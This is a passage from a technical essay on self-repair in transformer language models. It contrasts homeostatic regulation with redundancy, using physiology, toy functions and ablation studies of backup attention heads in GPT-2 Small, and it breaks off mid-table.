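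In practice, self-repair often does limited harm to circuit analysis. A researcher tracing a circuit mainly needs to decide which components belong in it, and a few usually matter far more than the rest. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation would still identify those few even if it underestimated their effects by a large proportion. McGrath and colleagues note that compensation is usually below 100%, so ablation still gives some signal. Self-repair is a bigger problem for borderline components, whose inclusion can depend on how much repair each one gets, and for narrow tasks on which the repair is complete. One such task is the indirect-object task in small models, which researchers have used heavily to develop and test their methods.

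Adding up the effects of single ablations doesn't solve the problem either. If two heads can each stand in for the other, removing either one does little damage but removing both does a lot, so the sum is too low. The sum can also be too high. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Cancelling the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 in separate experiments raised the prediction loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of loss), but cancelling all three together raised it by only 8.07. A plausible reason is that the repeated layers rely on one another, so removing one also disrupts the others, and the separate experiments count some of the same damage more than once.

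### What attribution methods do about it

Compensation also causes trouble for the fast methods that researchers use when a model has too many components to ablate one by one. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could replace, and each replacement needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

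estimated effect = (replacement output − normal output) · gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the score changes as a component's output starts to change. Computing the estimate takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate until the output reaches its replacement value.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this assumption can hide components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as happens under strong self-repair. Suppose replacing a head's output directly lowers a logit by 1.0 and later components add back 0.9, for a total effect of −0.1. If the estimate of the later response is 10% too large, at 0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, and the head looks a tenth as important as it is.

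Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer is the one that compensates, the cancellation disappears and the method can detect the component. Kramár and colleagues checked the three most serious misses that GradDrop had corrected. In two of them, the component's direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times its total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The third component had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain that miss.

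Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error more generally. If *δ* is the change in a component's output and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that output, then

error ≈ ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

This term measures how much the gradient changes on the way to the replacement value. Zhang and Wang found that it comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so corrections based on the component alone made the estimates worse. Dividing the size of the error term by the size of the original estimate gives a score that flags unreliable results, and adding the term to the estimate corrects them. A five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

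These methods estimate the total effect with less compute, but self-repair distorts the total effect itself. If later components fully compensate for a head's loss, its total effect is zero, and a perfect estimate would also be zero. GradDrop may still put such a head on the list of candidates, but Kramár and colleagues then check the candidates with real replacements, which would rule the head out.

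Finding such heads, and the backups that hide them, requires intervening on more than one component. Zhang and Wang's correction omits interactions between components because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Gong and colleagues avoid testing every pair by first ablating a set of known primary heads, then ranking the other heads by how much more the model depends on each. To check the ranking, they measure how much performance falls when they keep each head from responding to the ablation. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, which covered name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads are not self-repaired, but their measure counts only the repair of direct effects, and induction heads often work through later heads.

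## What homeostatic regulation would require

When a researcher removes a head, later components often compensate for part of its lost effect, but that alone is not regulation. Physiologists have argued for a century about how to define regulation, and most of their definitions require more than an output that changes less than expected.

### Homeostasis in physiology

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926 for the steady internal conditions that a living body maintains. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) recounts that he chose the Greek root for "similar" over the one for "same" because these conditions vary within a range. For example, blood glucose normally varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre, and serious symptoms appear only when it falls to about 45.

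The stricter textbook definition came later, from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that began in the 1940s. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, lists four parts: a controlled variable, a sensor for it, a comparator that checks the reading against a reference value (the set point), and an effector that reduces the difference. For blood pressure, the sensors are receptors in the walls of large arteries, and the comparator is a cluster of nerve cells in the brainstem. When the pressure rises, nerves slow the heart and let the blood vessels widen, which lowers the pressure, and the receptors detect that change too.

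In 1965 the physiologist Harold Hammel wrote the rule for body temperature as an equation:

*R* − *R*₀ = *α*(*T* − *T*ₛ)

*T* is the measured temperature, *T*ₛ is the set point, *R* is the metabolic rate and *R*₀ is its resting level. The constant *α* is how much the body responds per degree of deviation. The response changes *T*, which completes the feedback loop.

A set point can move. A person with a fever shivers to hold a higher temperature, and a hibernating mammal still regulates its temperature, but around a lower value. Physiologists disagree about whether the set point physically exists in the body. Bechtel and Bich describe how Andrej Romanovsky rejected Hammel's proposed thermostat in the brain, arguing that several independent loops settle at a "balance point" without comparing anything to a stored value. Others keep the term "set point" as shorthand for the value that an animal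 behaves as if it were defending. By that standard, it would be enough to show that later components in a transformer respond as if to a deviation from some value, even if nobody finds a stored number.

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) argues that one must know which variable matters, and which of its values are acceptable, before discussing regulation. For an animal, survival determines both. Ashby then judges a regulator by how little one can learn from the variable about what disturbed it. If two water baths are exposed to similar draughts and cold flasks, the better bath is the one whose temperature record reveals less about those disturbances. Nobody specifies an internal variable that a language model must hold steady, so a researcher who thinks the model regulates something has to propose one.

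Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, use a stricter criterion, which requires a dedicated subsystem that works independently of the process it controls. In a swimming bacterium, for instance, receptors and signalling proteins change how the flagella rotate in response to chemicals outside the cell, not to the cell's own metabolism. When the product of a chain of reactions slows the enzyme that starts the chain, this is negative feedback, but Bich and colleagues call the result stability, not regulation.

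Some of their conditions do not carry over to neural networks. For example, they require the organism to produce the regulating subsystem itself, which has no clear counterpart in a network that engineers train from outside. But their complaint about biology does apply to self-repair. They think biologists have classified compensation by its effects and paid too little attention to how the system achieves it, and the self-repair formula also measures compensation by its effects.

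### Other ways to limit a loss

Several simpler arrangements also protect an output. One is redundancy, which biologists often define narrowly as identical parts with identical functions. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, gives the example of pacemaker cells, many of which generate the same heartbeat. Another is degeneracy, in which parts with different structures can do the same job. The standard example, which *Brain's Best Kept Secret* also uses, is the genetic code, where several three-letter codons can stand for one amino acid. *Networked buffering* points out that degenerate parts may work alike in some conditions and differently in others.

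Attention heads in a trained model do not have identical weights, so what interpretability researchers call redundancy is usually closer to degeneracy. Neither redundancy nor degeneracy needs a sensor or a reference, and neither is enough to produce self-repair. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 to a logit, and a researcher removes one. If the other still adds 0.5, the logit falls by the full direct effect of the lost head, and measured self-repair is zero. For self-repair to occur, something must make the remaining head add more or another component subtract less.

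Passive buffering absorbs part of a change without comparing anything to a reference. When blood glucose rises, some of it flows into loose connective tissue under the skin and around the muscles, then returns when the blood level drops. Cannon counted this as homeostasis, but a narrower definition would exclude it because nothing in the tissue detects that glucose is too high. The nearest counterpart in a transformer is the final normalization, which rescales whatever residual stream it receives.

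Compensation can also be a built-in response to one known disturbance. Billman calls this feedforward regulation and illustrates it with a furnace that starts as soon as someone opens a window, before the room has cooled. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give a biological case. If a stream of icy air blows past a cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because sensors in the skin have already triggered a response. A second mechanism, which reacts to blood temperature, serves as a reserve.

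Conant and Ashby count both mechanisms as regulation and think the anticipatory one is better. By their definition, a backup head that switched on whenever one particular head was missing could qualify. The dispute about self-repair concerns a narrower claim, that later components respond to the loss in the output and not just to the absence of one signal. A backup head triggered only by that absence would not respond if something else caused the same loss.

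### Two toy functions

McGrath and colleagues built a minimal model to show how different mechanisms can hide an ablation equally well. An input *u* sets the value of a component *x*, so *x* = *u* in the intact model. A later component computes a function *f*, and the output is

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

They then asked which functions leave *y* unchanged when a researcher sets *x* to zero, and gave two answers:

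- erasure: *f* = −*x*
- self-repair: *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise

With erasure, the later component always cancels *x*, so the output is zero in both runs. With self-repair, the later component adds nothing when *x* has its normal value and adds *u* when *x* does not, so the output is *u* in both runs. If *u* is 1, the later component's contribution rises by 1 in both cases, from −1 to 0 with erasure and from 0 to 1 with self-repair, and the self-repair formula from the first section gives the same value for both.

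The second function is still not a regulator in Hammel's sense, because it detects that *x* has dropped but not by how much. If *x* drops only to half its normal value, *f* supplies all of *u*, and the output rises to 1.5*u*. A graded version would be *f* = *u* − *x*, which adds exactly what is missing and keeps the output at *u* for any value of *x*.

This graded version equals the erasure function plus *u*. On any one prompt *u* is a constant, so both functions fall by one unit for every unit that *x* gains. Unlike the erasure function, the regulator needs *u* as an input. It can't recover *u* from *x*, because the researcher has changed *x*, so the information has to reach the later component by another route.

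Homeostatic regulation of a specific answer would itself require some redundancy, because the model must hold some information about that answer in more than one place. If the ablated head were the only component that had computed the answer "Mary", later components could not restore it, even if they detected that something was missing. Evidence of redundancy is therefore not, by itself, evidence against regulation.

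### Why partial restoration proves little

Measured repair is usually incomplete, but this does not rule out regulation. Conant and Ashby argue that a regulator driven by error can succeed only partially, because an error has to occur before it can act. Their argument applies to a device that senses only the final outcome. A later layer can read the damage before the model has formed its output, so it could in principle repair all of it. It could also respond too weakly to do so and still be a regulator.

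Partial repair is no evidence for regulation either. Compare a counterweight, which cancels a fixed share of a head's contribution *x*, with a regulator that corrects the same share of any deviation from a reference *s*:

- counterweight: *y* = 2 + *x* − 0.7*x*
- regulator: *y* = *b* + *x* + 0.7(*s* − *x*), where *b* + 0.7*s* = 2

The terms 2 and *b* stand for everything the rest of the model contributes. If the head normally writes *x* = 1, both outputs are 2.3. Removing the head lowers both to 2.0. The head's direct effect was 1, but the output falls by only 0.3, so both show 70% repair. Trying other values of *x* would not distinguish the formulas, because both simplify to *y* = 2 + 0.3*x*.

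Recording a later component's direct effects before and after an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, cannot distinguish a regulator from a counterweight. If *s* is 1, the regulator's correction is zero in the intact model and 0.7 after the ablation, whereas the counterweight contributes −0.7 and then zero. But a component can also write a constant that doesn't depend on the head. A counterweight that always added 0.7 on top of its cancelling would contribute exactly the same values as the regulator, and the rest of the model could contribute 0.7 less to keep the output the same.

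The regulator and the counterweight behave differently when something else disturbs the output. In the regulator's formula, *x* is the controlled variable, which in this example the head alone determines. Suppose another component changes that variable by an amount *d*, at a point where the later component can still read it. The regulator corrects the sum *x* + *d*, while the counterweight responds only to the head and leaves all of *d* uncorrected. The two also behave differently if the reference changes.

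| Condition | Counterweight output | Regulator output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, *x* = 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Head removed, *x* = 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Head intact, another component subtracts 1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Head intact, reference *s* rises by 1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The third row is less decisive in a real transformer, where a later component may cancel 70% of whatever lies along some direction in the residual stream, regardless of which component put it there. Such a component would also give 2.0 in the third row. Formally, it is a proportional regulator with a fixed reference. It limits how far the output strays from a constant, but that constant doesn't depend on what the output should be for a particular prompt. Only a shift in the reference, as in the last row, would distinguish it from a regulator whose reference varies with the prompt.

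### Whether a forward pass can contain feedback

A thermostat changes a room's temperature and then measures it again. In a transformer, a layer that responds to an ablation can't restore the earlier layer's output, and it never receives the result of its own correction. If feedback requires this loop, a forward pass contains none, and McGrath and colleagues' description of the late MLPs' effect as "negative-feedback/erasure" is only an analogy.

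The opposite view treats depth as time. The residual stream carries a running estimate *v*, and each layer reads the estimate that earlier layers have left and adds a change. If every layer corrects a fraction *k* of the remaining deviation, then

*v*(next layer) = *v* + *k*(*s* − *v*)

Suppose the reference is 2, *k* is 0.5, and an ablation leaves the estimate at 1. The next three layers bring it to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Each layer reads the effects of the layers before it, but not its own. A thermostat's readings and responses also form a one-way chain over time, because it can't change its past readings. This process resembles iterative inference, the idea that successive layers refine a single estimate.

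The second view is coherent, but it would require training to produce a similar correction in many layers, because each layer has its own weights, whereas a thermostat uses the same mechanism every time. If the view is right, several layers should respond in turn, each correcting less than the one before. If a researcher held the first of these layers at its normal output, the next ones should correct more. A single layer that responds strongly, such as attention layer 20 in Chinchilla, would be making one correction rather than forming a feedback loop.

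Regulation in the sense that matters here could occur without a loop, because even a single correction can depend on the size of a deviation. But without a loop, a model could regulate a variable only if it is present in the residual stream before the last layers, in a form that a later component can read.

### Four tests

1. Is the response graded by the deviation? Instead of only removing a head, a researcher can halve its output or double it. A regulator's correction should grow with the deviation and change direction when the output is too high. A flat stretch around the normal value would not count against it, since Cannon allowed a variable to drift within limits before the body's more complex responses set in. Grading rules out a simple switch, like the self-repair toy function, but a counterweight would pass this test too.

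2. Does the response follow any disturbance of the variable, or only one source? The researcher can lower the same logit by the same amount through a different head, through an MLP, or by adding a vector straight to the residual stream. Compensation wired to one head should disappear, while a regulator should respond about as strongly as before. The disturbance must enter before the responding component and in a form it can read, or even a good regulator will miss it.

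3. Which variable does the response hold steady? It is nearly always possible to find something that stays constant. Ashby notes that making one variable do the opposite of another is the same as keeping their sum constant, so even the erasure function "holds" *x* + *f* at zero. The researcher should therefore name the variable in advance and check whether it varies less, across many disturbances, when later components can respond than when they are frozen at their normal outputs. The correct token's logit, its lead over a rival and the overall size of the residual stream are all candidates, and a response that steadies one may leave the others free to move.

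4. Is there a reference that does not depend on the ablated part? The researcher would leave the head alone, change what the rest of the model indicates the answer should be, and see whether the value that the response pushes towards moves as well. With a counterweight, there is no such value to move. The difficulty is that a changed reading has two possible causes. *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control* quotes a warning by the physiologists Woods and Ramsay that a disturbance may have forced the variable away from its defended value, or the defended value itself may have moved. A person with a rising fever and a person overheating in the sun are both too warm, but the first shivers and the second sweats, so the direction of the response shows which has happened. Ablation can mix the two causes, because a replacement output that makes the prompt look like a different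 text may shift the reference along with the variable.

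## The case that later heads respond to the loss

One literal reading of self-repair is that later heads respond to the loss of a head by taking over its function. McGrath and colleagues took this view when they contrasted "actively self-repairing computations" with redundancy. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups, which do little in the intact model and become important once the primary heads fail. Rushing and Nanda also assumed at first that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but they became more cautious after finding that normalization, whose function is not repair, produces part of the effect.

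If this reading is right, later heads should change what they do when the primary heads are ablated, and the output should depend on that change. Gong and colleagues tested both predictions on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small.

### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating a backup head in the intact model does little damage, because the primary heads are still doing the job. Ablating it after the primary heads are gone should do more. Gong and colleagues built a search method on this difference and called it conditional co-ablation. The researcher chooses a set of primary heads, *S*. For every other head *u*, the method measures the effect of ablating *u* twice, once with *S* present and once with *S* already ablated. The head's score is the growth in its effect:

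growth(*u*) = *E*(*z*[*S*] − *z*[*S* and *u*]) − *E*(*z*[nothing] − *z*[*u*])

Each *z* is the full list of logits after ablating whatever is in the brackets, and *E* measures the size of a change in the logits. *E* is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. A shift common to all logits doesn't affect the variance, and tokens that are unlikely in the intact model get little weight.

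A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. On the indirect-object task, the growth in importance averaged 0.076 for the known backup heads and about zero for the other heads.

Gong and colleagues use a small example to prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can miss a backup entirely:

logits = rest + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*] · *w*

Here *q* is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are ablated. The backup's activation *b* is normally 1, and *w* is a change in the logits that favours the right answer. When the primary heads are present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of *b*. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero, just as for an irrelevant head that never affects the output. When the primary heads are ablated, the bracket equals *b*, so the backup supplies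 all of *w*, while the irrelevant head still supplies nothing.

The proof holds regardless of why the backup is dormant. Since (1 − *q*)*b* equals *b* − *qb*, the equation also describes a backup that always writes *b* and a primary path that cancels it.

A second proof shows that, with one primary head, the change in *u*'s effect equals the effect of ablating both heads minus the sum of their separate effects. With several primary heads, it also includes the interactions among larger groups. A change in *u*'s effect therefore means that *u* and the primary heads do not contribute independently to the output, which could also be true of heads that are merely redundant.

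### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as *S* and ranked the other 141 heads. They checked where the ranking placed the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had listed in 2022. They scored rankings by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

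| What the ranking uses | Are the name movers ablated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head | No | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | Compares both conditions | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct effect on the logit difference | Compares both conditions | 0.971 |
| Correlation of output size with the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
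| Attention to the right name | No | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the ablated model with the intact one. Measuring only the ablated model gives an AUC of 0.758, because heads that already mattered before the ablation still rank high. When Gong and colleagues made the same comparison using attribution patching with GradDrop, the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.938.

Because only eight of the 141 heads are known backups, a ranking can have a high AUC and still place many heads that aren't known backups near the top. Four of the known backups ranked in the top eight, and six ranked in the top twenty. Some of the other highly ranked heads may also compensate, since the 2022 list may be incomplete.

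That list also came from an experiment that ablated the name movers, which gives an advantage to any method that also ablates them. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little directly to the answer. Three of the five heads they found were also on the 2022 list. Conditional co-ablation identified the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating each head on its own in the intact model.

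The last two rows of the table suggest that the backups are less hidden than the proof implies. Looking for heads that are active on the same prompts as the name movers, or that attend to the right name, finds the backups almost as well without any ablation. The proof covers perfectly dormant heads and measurements of one head at a time, but the real backups already add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. Their resemblance to the name movers is visible there, even though ablating them one at a time doesn't reveal them.

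A high score does not prove that a head responds. Heads 9.0 and 9.7, for instance, come too early to respond to the name movers, so any growth in their effect must come from later components or the final normalization. The score also counts changes in the output that don't affect the answer. For each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the measured effect (by squared size) lay along the direction that separates the right name from the wrong one. Showing that the backups repair the answer takes more direct measurements.

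### How the backups respond

The clearest evidence comes from Gong and colleagues, who measured the direct contributions of different groups of heads to the logit difference before and after zeroing the name movers.

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference at the output | 2.57 | 2.29 |

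The ablated heads contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, yet it falls by only 0.28. The backups' contribution nearly triples, a gain of about 1.1, but the other 133 heads together gain slightly more, about 1.2. These include the negative heads, which now have less to suppress. The backups therefore account for only about half of the attention heads' compensation.

Gong and colleagues cite head 10.6 as an example of a dormant backup. In the intact model it attends to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference, and after the ablation it adds 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues detected no response in the same head when they changed the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps and measured how much the answer depended on 10.6 at each step. The estimated change was within two standard errors of zero. The two experiments altered the name movers differently and measured different effects,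 so both results could be right, but 10.6 is a weak example of a backup taking over.

The evidence is better for the backups as a group. As Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers one after another, the backups' average output rose to 3%, 8% and then 15% above its level in the intact model. In another experiment, they kept all three name movers but scaled down those heads' output.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Backups' output size (intact = 1) | Further loss from ablating a backup | Further loss from ablating a random head |
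|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backups' output and importance both grow in nearly equal steps, unlike the all-or-nothing self-repair function in McGrath and colleagues' toy model. Averaging could hide some switching, because heads that switch on at different thresholds would together produce a gradual rise. The even steps also fit Ahmad and colleagues' view that later components respond in fixed proportion to the earlier signal.

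To test whether the output depends on this response, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell to about 1.7, which is 0.57 lower than with the ablation alone. Since the backups' normal outputs were still present, the extra loss must come from preventing their response. It is only about half of the 1.1 increase in their direct contribution, probably in part because other heads compensated when the backups were held fixed.

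Freezing the eight heads that ranked highest in conditional co-ablation caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37. But a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a better set of backups. Freezing the eight heads whose activity best matched the name movers' caused a drop of 1.97, but ablating them reproduced the effect of ablating the known backups much less closely.

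### Other ablated heads

The backups might become more important after any sufficiently large disturbance. To check this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in average depth, damage to the answer and overall change in the output. Ablating these sets instead of the name movers identified the backups with an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Ablating the S-inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.69, and ablating the induction heads gave 0.36. Ablating four unrelated heads along with the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

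Gong and colleagues conclude that the recovery depends on which circuit is removed rather than on how strongly the model is disturbed. LayerNorm rescaling does not explain the recovery either, since the AUC rose to 0.983 when they froze every LayerNorm's scale. These results support a specific link between the name movers and their backups, but a mechanism that regulated the answer itself should also respond when something else causes the same loss.

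However, the matched sets may not have caused the same initial loss. The researchers matched the damage that remained after the model compensated, which was about 0.3 logits for the name movers. Ablating a set that the model barely compensates for could do that much damage while removing far less direct contribution than the name movers' 2.52 logits.

The method is much less informative about repair in other parts of the model. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests across four kinds of primary head, freezing each later head to measure how much repair it carried out. The method's scores usually agreed in direction with these measurements, but only weakly. The table gives the average rank correlation for each kind of primary head, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

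| Ablated heads | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.030 |
| Average | 0.123 |

The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.047 to 0.201, so the agreement is probably real but weak. Even for the name movers, the agreement is only 0.204. It may be weak partly because most heads repair almost nothing, which makes their order largely noise. Still, growth in a head's ablation effect is clearly a poor guide to how much that head repairs.

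### Iterative inference

The freezing experiments show that some heads respond, but not why a later head would be able to replace another head's function. Rushing and Nanda suggest the iterative inference hypothesis, which they call speculative. Its basic idea predates transformers. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed that successive layers refine estimates of the same features instead of computing entirely new ones.

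In Rushing and Nanda's version, the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the error in that guess. Ablating a head leaves a worse guess, so the later layers have more error to reduce. Compensation would then be a side effect of how the model normally works, and no component would need to be dedicated to it. Because the model does not have the true next token, a layer can only reduce the error relative to an answer that it computes from the text.

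Several studies of intact models support the idea of gradual refinement. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) decoded predictions from intermediate layers and described the models as working by "guess-then-refine". *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) ran a chosen range of layers repeatedly on the same residual stream, without changing any weights, and found modest but consistent gains in accuracy. If those layers improve a guess, a second pass might well improve it further. But these results don't show that layers correct more when the guess is worse, because a layer can improve a guess by adding the same useful information whether or not anything is missing.

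Rushing and Nanda also describe a more specific process. An early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first head able to do the task reads this signal, does the task and writes a second signal that the task is complete. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal remains in the residual stream and the second never appears, so a later head does the task. This would fit the Chinchilla result, where ablating attention layer 18 strongly changed layer 20 but left the other attention layers almost unchanged. The other layers would have had no task left to do once layer 20 had done it.

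Two observations about the name movers fit this account. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes move names without an ablation, so they don't act only when other heads fail. Rushing and Nanda also gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, which is equivalent to zeroing everything in between. The backups then began to move names, which suggests that both groups respond to the same signal.

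Rushing and Nanda's other main evidence is what they call self-repressing heads. They took a head's output, added it to the residual stream that the same head reads, and ran the model again. A head never receives its own output in a normal run, so the experiment imitates an earlier head that has already written the same output. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, adding one, three or five times the original output reduced the head's direct effect in proportion to the amount added. They suggest that such heads may write a signal that their task is no longer needed.

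The result also has simpler explanations. A head whose weights oppose a particular direction in the residual stream would behave the same way without detecting that a task is complete. Adding a large vector also makes the stream larger, so the normalization before the head shrinks everything else the head reads. Adding an unrelated vector of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from this. Not all heads repress themselves, either. Some are self-reinforcing, meaning their direct effect grows when they receive their own output, and others show a mixture of the two.

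The unidentified signal that most backups responded to in McDougall and colleagues' query experiments could be a completion signal. It would have to identify the copied name as well as mark the task as done, because the backups attend less to that name in particular. A head that responds to the absence of such a signal is not measuring an error in the prediction. If something else lowered the logit of "Mary" while the signal was intact, this mechanism would not make the head respond.

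### Induction heads as a counterexample

If layers generally correct whatever is missing, self-repair should not be confined to a few tasks. Rushing and Nanda list previous token heads and induction heads as apparent exceptions. They suggest that models may need these basic operations on every text and so have dedicated heads for them. They also doubt that later layers could easily repeat the work of S-inhibition heads, which depends on a complex circuit.

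Later experiments show that models can often continue a repeated sequence after losing their main induction heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-2 Small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can't predict random tokens the first time, so any drop in prediction loss on the second block measures copying from context. Replacing the outputs of the five main induction heads with their averages removed 60.8% of that gain. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, whereas random groups of the same size and depth removed a median of 1.9%. Wang had identified the group from the weights alone, by looking for heads whose outputs align with what other heads read.

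About 39% of the copying remained after the five main heads were ablated, and the other heads in the group accounted for most of what remained. But the experiment did not measure whether these heads changed their outputs, so they may have just continued to make their usual contributions.

That explanation is almost certainly right for a small model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). The model's strongest induction head, Head 3, reached about 98% accuracy on the task when the researchers turned off every other head in the second layer. When they turned off only Head 3, the remaining heads also reached about 98%. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so the remaining heads made up for the loss of Head 3 without responding to it.

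Gong and colleagues' freezing experiment isolates a response. The rank correlation for induction heads was 0.193, close to the 0.204 for name movers. In each of eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues also ablated the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as ablating the same four with ten random heads. In five of the models, it also did more damage than ablating the four with the next ten induction heads. These larger losses show that other heads can support copying, but they don't show that those heads change when the main ones are gone.

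The evidence for a response among induction heads is therefore weak, but it is about as strong as the evidence from the same test for name movers, which everyone agrees are repaired. There is less evidence against the other exceptions. Gong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.066 for S-inhibition heads, and they did not test previous token heads as a primary set.

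## The case that compensation is redundancy

The small induction model kept its accuracy without Head 3, although its other heads behaved exactly as before. On the redundancy view, most compensation works in much the same way. The model contains several heads that can do the same job, and ablating one reveals the spares. No component has to detect a loss, and the model does not correct its output towards a reference value.

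There is good evidence that models contain spare heads. But spare heads alone do not produce self-repair as researchers measure it.

### Backup heads that already move names

Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, which researchers at first took to be a different kind of head from the name movers, also move names on more varied text when nothing is ablated. An ablation therefore only changes whether the backups use this existing ability on the indirect-object task.

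The eight backup heads show weak signs of the ability on that task too. Wang and colleagues found that, from the last word of the sentence, the three name movers direct 59% of their attention to the right name on average. Gong and colleagues measured 19% for the backups and 3% for other heads.

This ability also predicts which heads will compensate. Gong and colleagues identified five likely backups from the intact model alone. After ablating the name movers, they held these five heads at their normal outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.51. Holding control heads from the same layers, with similar effects in the intact model, at their normal outputs lowered it by 0.13.

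The backups also began to move names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the name movers' input. That input must therefore already contain what the backups need, without any output from the name movers.

The transplant isn't fully independent of ablation. Two of the name movers are in layer 9, so a backup in layer 10 that is given their input no longer receives anything layer 9 wrote, including those two heads' output. A head that compared the name movers' output with an expected value might therefore respond as it does to ablation. The transplant shows that the backups can do the name movers' job from the same information, but it doesn't show what normally stops them.

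### Head pruning and the ensemble view

The idea that transformers have spare heads predates the work on self-repair. Michel and colleagues' 2019 test on BERT suggested it, and in the same year Voita and colleagues pruned a 6-layer translation model with 48 attention heads. Most of those heads were dispensable, with only a few critical. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, the pruned model needed only 21% of the attention parameters.

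Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may help explain why removing single heads does so little damage. Pruning results can't show whether it does, because they include only the final task score. A head may be dispensable because it contributed nothing, because the model had enough margin to give the right answer without it, or because other heads changed what they did.

A related idea came from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks whose layers add to a running sum, as a transformer's do. With two layers *f*₁ and *f*₂ and input *x*, the output is

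*x* + *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x* + *f*₁(*x*))

Information can pass through each layer or skip it, so a network with *n* layers has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Deleting one layer leaves half of them intact. Veit and colleagues found that deleting a single layer from a trained network usually did little damage, and they compared the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined.

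The same equation shows where self-repair would have to come from. Deleting *f*₁ leaves *x* + *f*₂(*x*), so the second layer's output changes by

*f*₂(*x*) − *f*₂(*x* + *f*₁(*x*))

Ablating the first layer can change the second layer's output. With the final normalization held fixed, self-repair is the amount by which this change raises the answer's logit. If the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, the change is zero. The network may still give the right answer using the second layer's usual contribution, even though the second layer hasn't compensated for the first.

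In an ensemble of independent parts, removing some parts would not change what the others contribute. Later work on language models has measured this change, and it is often well above zero. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to retrieving the right name, downstream changes restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from increased contributions by the remaining heads and MLPs, excluding the heads that suppress the answer.

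### How spare heads can produce self-repair

Spare heads can compensate only if something makes the effect of one head depend on whether the other is present. The table compares four arrangements of two heads, A and B. In the first three, a head that writes its answer adds 1 directly to the logit.

| Arrangement | Logit with both heads | Without A | Without either | Self-repair when A is removed |
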